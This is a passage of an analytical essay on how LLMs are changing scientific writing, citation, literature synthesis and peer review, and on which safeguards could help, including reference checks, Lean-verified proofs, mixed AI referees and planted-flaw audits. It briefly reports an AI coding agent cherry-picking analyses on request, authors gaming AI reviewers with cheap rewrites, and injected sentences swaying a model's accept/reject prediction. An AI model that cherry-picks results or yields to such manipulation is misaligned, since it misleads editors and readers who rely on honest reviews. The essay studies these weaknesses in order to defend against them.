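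They also found that polished writing has become a worse guide to quality. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

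One possible reason is that very complex writing in an LLM-assisted paper indicates that the LLM wrote most of it and the author contributed little. Whatever the reason, busy referees who take fluent, technical prose as a sign of careful work will be misled more often. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. That would hurt error correction, because famous authors' mistakes would get less scrutiny and unknown critics' objections would get less attention.

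The results for reading and citing were more encouraging. After Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open books 26 percent more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. The chatbot may have attracted a different kind of user to Bing, which would explain some of the change. But authors who adopted LLMs were also 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations.

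These authors individually draw on a wider range of work, but the community as a whole may not. Suppose ten researchers each cite ten papers, with no overlap, for a total of 100. If an assistant then persuades them all to cite the same 20 papers, each reference list doubles in length, but the group cites only 20 papers. The shift towards less-cited work suggests that this isn't happening on a large scale, though the data predate newer LLMs that can search and reason at length.

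### Broader by one measure, narrower by another

The same papers can look broad or narrow depending on the measure. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 69,209 papers in health informatics. Papers with signs of LLM help each covered fewer topics and were closer to the center of those topics, but they cited work on a wider range of topics. This could be because LLMs describe papers in more conventional terms while also helping authors find literature from other specialties.

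Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists and found that the average scientist published in 2.8 fields in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2022 and about 16 percent above the earlier trend. In major fields, papers also became less concentrated in a few of the more than 3,000 topics the researchers tracked. This is good evidence that research is not narrowing to fewer topics, but these measures would not detect narrowing within a topic.

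The study also shows that comparing AI users with other scientists can be misleading. Scientists whose recent papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing worked in more fields than their matched peers, but they had already done so before ChatGPT. The gap widened after 2022, so AI may have added to it. In data from 2025 alone, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of AI.

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, reduced this problem by comparing each author's papers with that author's other work in the same field. In 2021, papers with more AI-like text cited a much broader mix of fields, but by 2024 this link was only about a third as strong. The change is hard to interpret because hardly anyone was writing papers with LLMs in 2021, so the score for AI-like text must have mostly measured writing style that year, but by 2024 it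 also measured LLM use.

The table lists the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Kind of AI | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Mostly machine learning before LLMs | AI papers and other papers in the same field | Distance to the most remote paper |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | LLMs, judged by their release date | All papers before and after 2022 | Average distance between papers |
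| Kusumegi and colleagues | LLMs used in writing or search | Authors before and after adoption, and similar non-adopters | Age, type and popularity of cited works |
| Zheng and colleagues | LLMs, judged by date and writing style | Scientists before and after 2022 | Number and variety of fields |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | None in particular | New papers and recent earlier ones | Share of closely matching text |

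### What would decide between them

The easiest next step would be to apply each study's measure to the other's data, by computing knowledge extent for each year of the 2.5 million full texts and average term distances for AI and non-AI papers in the *Nature* study. If AI papers were narrower on both measures and whole fields were stable on both, the studies would disagree because one compares AI papers with non-AI papers and the other compares whole fields across years.

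*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to testing whether AI causes narrowing. The study examined grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health, comparing proposals by the same investigator. Proposals whose text showed more LLM use were closer to what the agency had recently funded. For NSF grants, going from low to high LLM use lowered a project's distinctiveness rank by about 5 percentile points.

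Qian and colleagues also tested whether style alone explained this. They had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, which changed the wording but not the science, and average distinctiveness hardly changed. Most studies of narrowing lack this check. The check doesn't rule out that investigators use LLMs more for their safer projects and write up the unusual ones themselves.

Random assignment would remove that possibility. A funder could choose 60 research specialties and pay for AI research assistants in 30 of them, chosen at random, two or three years before the rest. Many scientists in the other 30 would use AI anyway, so the funder would have to offer assistants much better than the tools scientists already had, and record AI use in both groups.

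The lottery should assign the assistant to whole specialties, because narrowing is a property of a community. Suppose only half the chemists in a specialty get it and converge on the method it recommends. The others may then move to the neglected method, where they face less competition, as Kitcher's prize hunters did. Research by the chemists with AI would look narrow even though the specialty as a whole had kept its variety.

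Before the lottery, the researchers should also list each specialty's rare topics and minority positions, then count how many still have active researchers five years later. If average distances stayed level in both groups but more of the listed topics and positions were abandoned in the specialties with AI, AI would be narrowing research in a way that the break test cannot detect. If the same number survived in both groups, the narrowness of AI papers would probably reflect where scientists choose to use AI and do little harm to the rest of the field.

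## Safeguards and the evidence behind each

Safeguards are easiest to trust when they deal with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Software can answer these questions, and a person can confirm the answers. Safeguards for matters of judgment are harder to test, because a journal rarely finds out which of its decisions were wrong.

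### Checking references and retractions

When a manuscript arrives, a journal can look up every reference in a database and ask the author about any that match no known work. This would catch most hallucinated citations, which now usually remain when a preprint becomes a published article. Baumann and colleagues oppose AI-written reviews, but they consider finding invented references a suitable use of AI tools because people can quickly verify the results. The journal can also check the reference list for retracted papers.

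The check must use an up-to-date database, since LLMs without web access fail to recognize most retractions. The check will also flag some real references by mistake. If one reference in 200 is real but missing from the database, a paper with 40 references has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If another 0.4 percent of references are invented, roughly the rate on arXiv in 2025, more than half of the flagged references will be real. A journal should therefore ask for a link or a copy before it rejects anything. Even so, authors who cite old, obscure or untranslated work will face more queries than others.

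The main objection is that the check misses subtler problems, such as a real paper cited for something it doesn't show. It also misses retractions that come later, unless the journal repeats the check on published articles.

### Re-running code and data

If authors submit their data and code, an AI agent can rerun the analysis and compare the output with the manuscript. This catches misreported numbers and results that can't be reproduced. In the immigration study, coding agents could do this with the original code but almost never matched the exact numbers without it. So requiring authors to share their code may matter more than the quality of the agent.

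People may still be as good as AI at reproducing published results. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study of reproducibility in quantitative social science, in which AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but not human-only ones. Reproducing results also requires computing time and, where the data are private, as with medical records, secure access to them.

A successful re-run shows only that the numbers follow from the data and the code. If the code wrongly drops half the patients, the re-run will too. An agent could also try reasonable alternatives, such as keeping those patients, and report how often the conclusion holds. But someone other than the paper's author should probably decide which alternatives are reasonable, because Claude Code has cherry-picked on request.

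### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it won't share an LLM's tendency to miss certain errors.

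The history of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows what formal verification adds. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. The mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, but withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*). In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence published a proof found with an Anthropic model, along with a complete formal version in Lean (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026).

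Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the new proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through it and understood it. For some proofs, trust has to rest almost entirely on the certificate. The Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break.

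People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal 0, so a statement that uses the wrong kind of number can look right and mean something else. Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, but Lean's kernel can't do it.

A proof can also have a certificate without anyone understanding it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in October that some of OpenAI's 372 new results had Lean certificates but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on one of the problems, found its proof nearly unreadable without AI help and the proof's citations often irrelevant. People can misread a correct theorem too. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, a computer scientist with 137,000 followers announced that the dream of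 quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

Formal proof helps little in most other sciences. Lean can check a derivation in a biology paper, but it can't detect mislabeled blood samples.

### AI reviews that inform but do not decide

For questions of judgment, the most common proposal is that AI should advise and people should decide, as at AAAI-26. This guards against AI verdicts that hardly depend on the paper. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-technology conference. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, which would not help an editor choose between them. o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter.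 The researchers did not tell the models how selective to be, which could explain some of the gap.

King and Worthington suggest a more ambitious version, which Turner describes:

1. The journal publishes an official review prompt.
2. Authors revise their paper against it as often as they like. They submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree.
3. The editor gets a second AI review, written from a private prompt.
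4. The editor makes the decision, and calls in human referees for hard cases.

This would save referees a lot of time, and authors would fix many errors before submitting. But the public prompt also lets authors test revisions against the AI reviewer until the score improves. An automated rewrite that raises AI scores without improving the science costs about 25 cents per paper, according to Baumann and colleagues. The private prompt makes gaming harder, but if both prompts run on the same model, the second review will probably miss the same flaws as the first. The editor also may not know which cases are hard, because a paper looks easy when nobody has noticed its flaw.

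Even when people make the decisions, they may defer to the AI. Baumann and colleagues warn that human reviewers who see AI suggestions may stop exercising independent judgment, and that their reviews may then become as similar to one another as AI reviews are. Editors can reduce this risk by collecting each referee's own report before showing them the AI review. Few of the AAAI-26 committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. This is some evidence that reviewers don't simply defer to the AI, though people don't always notice what has influenced them. Baumann and colleagues also cite a survey in which 56 percent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

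### Choosing referees who miss different flaws

An editor who uses several referees can choose them so that they tend to miss different flaws. Suppose a paper's first referee misses 40 percent of flaws and so does the second. The benefit of the second referee depends on the correlation between their misses:

| Correlation between misses | Flaws both miss | Extra flaws the second referee catches, per 100 |
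|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 0 |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the benefit of mixing models. Two reviews from different models together found 85 of 150 known errors, while two from the same model found 64. The reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, so the shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because one review in the mixed pair found as many errors alone as the same-model pair found together.

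Larger mixtures of AI systems can catch even more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A specialist who knows what such a paper should report might notice the gap, so journals could ask their human referees to look for missing information.

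*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either group was right about the paragraphs it flagged.

Editors should choose the combination of referees that leaves the fewest flaws undetected, even if another combination has a lower correlation between referees' misses. If the first referee misses 40 percent of flaws, adding a second who independently misses 80 percent would leave 32 percent undetected. Adding one who misses 40 percent, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two referees' misses, would leave 28 percent.

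A mixed panel produces more false alarms, because the editor receives every referee's mistaken complaints along with the valid ones. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 93 percent could come with many mistaken complaints that authors would have to answer. The best mixture will also change as companies release new models, and a journal will notice only if it keeps testing them.

### Regular planted-flaw audits

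Whenever a journal changes its AI referee, it could test the referee by planting known errors in copies of a set of papers and having it review both the original and altered versions. The results would show which flaws the referee misses, how often it reports flaws that aren't there, and whether the planted errors change its recommendation.

Audits can show which tools catch more errors. In Litvak's test, the worst system caught 30 errors, less than half as many as the best. The ranking can also depend on the field. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A specialized system called Skepthical found 71 percent of the astrophysics errors, significantly more than the 61 percent found by GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 77 percent and GPT-5.5 found 81 percent, but the difference was not significant.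 The systems ranked in almost the same order on subtle and blatant errors, so a small audit could rank tools without testing every level of difficulty.

But a small audit can't detect small changes. With 100 planted errors, a detection rate of 71 percent has a margin of error of at least 9 points. The journal would probably notice if an update lowered the rate to 50 percent, but would probably miss a drop to 65 percent.

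Baumann and colleagues would require tests against manipulation, an acceptable rate of false alarms, and publication of the prompts and model versions before a conference uses AI in reviewing. They cite false-alarm rates of up to 35 percent for current error-detection tools. Publishing the prompts and model versions conflicts somewhat with preventing manipulation, because authors who know the exact prompt and model can practice manipulating them. A journal could give the details to independent auditors instead, but then the public would have to trust the auditors.

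The strongest objection to planted flaws is that they may not resemble real ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the two compare. Experimenters tend to plant errors that are easy to insert and mark, such as a changed number, whereas a real paper may rest on a bad idea that affects the whole paper. Litvak's test papers and errors are also public, so developers may train their models on them. A journal would need new, private test papers, and could add real papers that later turned out to be wrong.

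### Relieving the overload

None of these checks will help much if referees have no time to do their job. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that the ACL language-technology conferences received more than 17,000 papers in one submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days.

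Bergstrom and Gross consider several ways to slow the loop between growing submissions and noisier reviews:

| Remedy | How it would help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting more papers without review | Saves referees for promising papers | Editors judge less accurately without referees |
| Making submission more costly | Discourages long shots | Fees favor richer authors, and extra requirements delay results |
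| Paying referees or giving prizes | Attracts more good reviewing | Some volunteers may stop, and somebody has to pay |
| Sending fewer revisions back to referees | Frees referees' time | Editors must judge the revisions themselves |
| Passing reviews from one journal to the next | Avoids repeated work | A mistaken review could follow a paper |
| Reducing the rewards for elite publication | Gives authors less reason to gamble | No journal can do it alone, and rewards also motivate good work |

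In the model with a single journal, rejecting papers without review benefited authors, readers and referees, though the benefits shrank when the editor's first impression was less accurate. Competing journals will reject too few papers this way because they share the same referees. If five journals draw equally on one pool, a journal that requests a review gets the whole benefit but bears only roughly a fifth of the resulting loss of referee time.

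Competition among journals also makes it hard for one journal to raise the cost of submitting. Bergstrom and Gross expect that researchers with the best papers would go elsewhere, since they have good chances anywhere. Those with weaker papers would accept the cost because they would face less competition from strong papers. A quota on submissions per author avoids charging anyone and makes use of authors' knowledge of how their own papers rank against each other. But a flat quota would be hard on people who run large laboratories, and might lead them to leave junior colleagues off papers.

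Bergstrom and Gross cite trials in which paying referees modest amounts made reviewing faster, at least in the short run. Faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, so prizes for the best reviews might do more for error correction.

Journals could catch more errors by passing reviews to one another. Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw that its author won't fix, and each journal's referees independently miss it 40 percent of the time. If the author can try three journals that don't share reviews, the chance that one of them publishes the paper is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. If the first journal passes on its reviews and later editors take them seriously, the chance falls to 40 percent. Authors should then have a right to reply, because journals would pass on false accusations too.

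### Standards for evidence reviews, and money for new data

Literature summaries need different safeguards. In 2025 Cochrane and three other organizations that synthesize evidence said in a position statement on AI that human reviewers are responsible for the finished review and should report any AI use that makes or suggests judgments. A stricter standard could also require disclosure of the databases the tool searched, the papers it could not open, the studies it excluded and how it weighed the rest. Readers could then see, for example, if the two largest trials were missing.

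People would have to check those lists, which would use up some of the time AI saves. Disclosure doesn't improve a review unless someone reads what was disclosed. A standard would be stronger if it included a performance test, in which a tool must find and correctly weigh the studies in reviews that experts have already completed. Tools now fail such tests often enough that a strict pass mark would exclude many of them.

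Better summaries can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected. Hao, Xu and colleagues, who found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, urge scientists to use AI to gather new kinds of data from previously inaccessible areas, and not only to analyze existing data faster. Funders could pay for measurements in neglected areas so that AI tools have data to work with there. Collecting new data addresses a likely cause of narrowing in research, whereas randomized or personalized AI advice would spread researchers only over options the tool already covers.

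New data can be very expensive, and some areas are neglected because they are unpromising. The evidence for the proposal is also only a correlation, since the researchers did not test whether new data would draw AI users to neglected topics. A funder could test this cheaply by listing more areas than it can afford, choosing among them by lottery, and comparing later activity in the funded and unfunded areas.

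### How far to let AI go

Advocates of more AI reviewing point out how badly the present system works. According to Turner, the psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington list long delays, little agreement between referees, missed errors, bias based on who the authors are, and resistance to unorthodox findings. Turner's own paper on AI in peer review has spent more than six months in review, partly because a reviewer was unavailable or unresponsive. Such delays directly slow error correction when the paper is a rebuttal or a failed replication.

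Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors partly cancel out, while AI errors are shared. An author who learns to please one human referee gains nothing with the next, but a single rewriting method works on several AI models. This is a good argument about errors that vary from person to person, but it fails for biases that most people share. If nearly all referees favor famous universities, adding more referees won't cancel the bias, and an AI that reads an anonymized manuscript might do better.

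The accountability argument for human editors doesn't depend on how accurate AI referees are. Turner thinks the decision about what a field should read belongs to a person who can answer for it. Authors can demand reasons from an editor, and a community can replace one who decides badly. If every journal relied on the same company's model, authors would have nowhere else to appeal, and the company would greatly influence what counts as knowledge. Baumann and colleagues therefore see full automation as a risky transfer of power even if the technical problems are solved.

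The other reason to keep people involved is to protect dissent, which kept the idea of continental drift alive. A referee who holds a minority view can argue for a paper that everyone else dislikes, whereas a model trained on the whole literature may lean towards the majority view. But human referees have a record of blocking unorthodox work, so keeping them protects dissent only if editors choose some who disagree with the majority.

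The case for using AI more in peer review is strongest for finding flaws, where speed and thoroughness matter and authors can dispute each point, and weakest for deciding what to publish. Journals may still be tempted to use AI for those decisions, because they save the most money when they no longer need to find human referees at all.

### A random share of human-only review

A journal that moves entirely to AI-assisted review can no longer find out what referees would have caught without AI. It could avoid this by randomly assigning a share of its papers, such as 10 percent, to referees who use no AI. Comparing the two groups of papers over several years would show whether AI was changing which papers the journal accepted and which errors got through. The AI-free reviews would also keep some referees in practice at reviewing by themselves.

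The ICML trial comes closest to this so far, but many reviewers broke its ban on LLMs. Kim and colleagues ran a classifier on reviews by people randomly assigned to a policy. It labeled 48 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent under the permissive policy.

Because the groups differ so little in actual AI use, comparing them requires a very large sample. Suppose AI help raises the share of reviews that catch a planted flaw from 30 to 40 percent. If everybody followed the rules, about 350 reviews per group would usually be enough to detect the improvement. If the policy changed AI use in only 13 out of 100 reviews, the difference between the groups would fall to 1.3 percentage points, and the journal would need more than 20,000 reviews per group. A small group of paid, supervised referees would therefore be more informative than a large group of volunteers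 who only promise not to use AI.

The main objection to assigning AI review by lottery is that it would be unfair to the authors who got worse reviews as a result. The comparison is needed because nobody yet knows which group that would be. Journals could limit the harm by telling authors about the lottery and, for papers reviewed only by humans, showing the editor an AI review after the editor has recorded a provisional decision.

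### A direct test of responsiveness

All these safeguards aim to keep a community's conclusions based on the evidence. Researchers could test them directly by adding strong contrary evidence to a literature and measuring whether and how soon AI summaries, reviews and citations reflect it.

To find out whether they reflect it, researchers could use private copies of real literatures:

1. Choose 100 claims that AI summaries currently endorse, and make two copies of the literature on each.
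2. Write a large new study of each claim in two versions that differ only in their results. One strongly supports the claim and the other strongly contradicts it. Have experts confirm that the contradictory version should change a careful reader's mind.
3. Add one version to each copy.
4. Using each copy in turn, have AI tools summarize the literature, review a manuscript that relies on the claim, and write a passage citing relevant work.

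Suppose the summaries endorse 95 of the 100 claims after a supportive study and 70 after a contradictory one. The tool's responsiveness is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, although experts think it should be close to 1. The researchers should separately count how many summaries mention the contradictory study, because the summaries might all mention it and still repeat the old conclusion. They should also try a weak contradictory study with, say, 20 participants, because otherwise a tool that always adopted the latest study's conclusion would get a perfect score.

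To measure how soon AI output reflects new evidence, researchers need to follow real studies. They could list large replications before the results are known and record how AI tools answer questions about each original claim. Once the results appear, they could repeat the questions every week and track how new papers cite the claim. If the tools' summaries changed within a month of a failed replication, but two years later most new papers still cited the claim without mentioning that replication, the delay would lie mainly with authors and journals, not the tools. Asking human experts the same questions would show whether the tools are slower than people.

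The private test needs a lot of expert time, and the invented studies must never reach the public internet, where they could mislead readers and enter future training data. Famous claims learned in training may also lead models to discount a new study. That would still be a valid result, since researchers who use these tools would face the same problem.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test, but Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one on AI reviews in *Beyond Final Decisions*. Their models wrote a summary of a paper, a critique and suggestions, then predicted whether the paper would be accepted. The researchers removed one of these texts at a time, or added a statement to it that was neutral or that favored acceptance or rejection, and checked whether the prediction changed. They found that the reviews did not consistently support the models' decisions.

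This experiment changes the review of a paper but leaves the paper's evidence unchanged. The added sentence favoring rejection is also closer to an instruction than to evidence, so a model could change its decision simply by following the suggestion. A small version of the full test could avoid both problems by starting from a published meta-analysis. Researchers would reverse the results of its two largest trials in private copies of the papers, give an AI tool the original and altered sets in separate sessions, and compare the conclusions of the two summaries.
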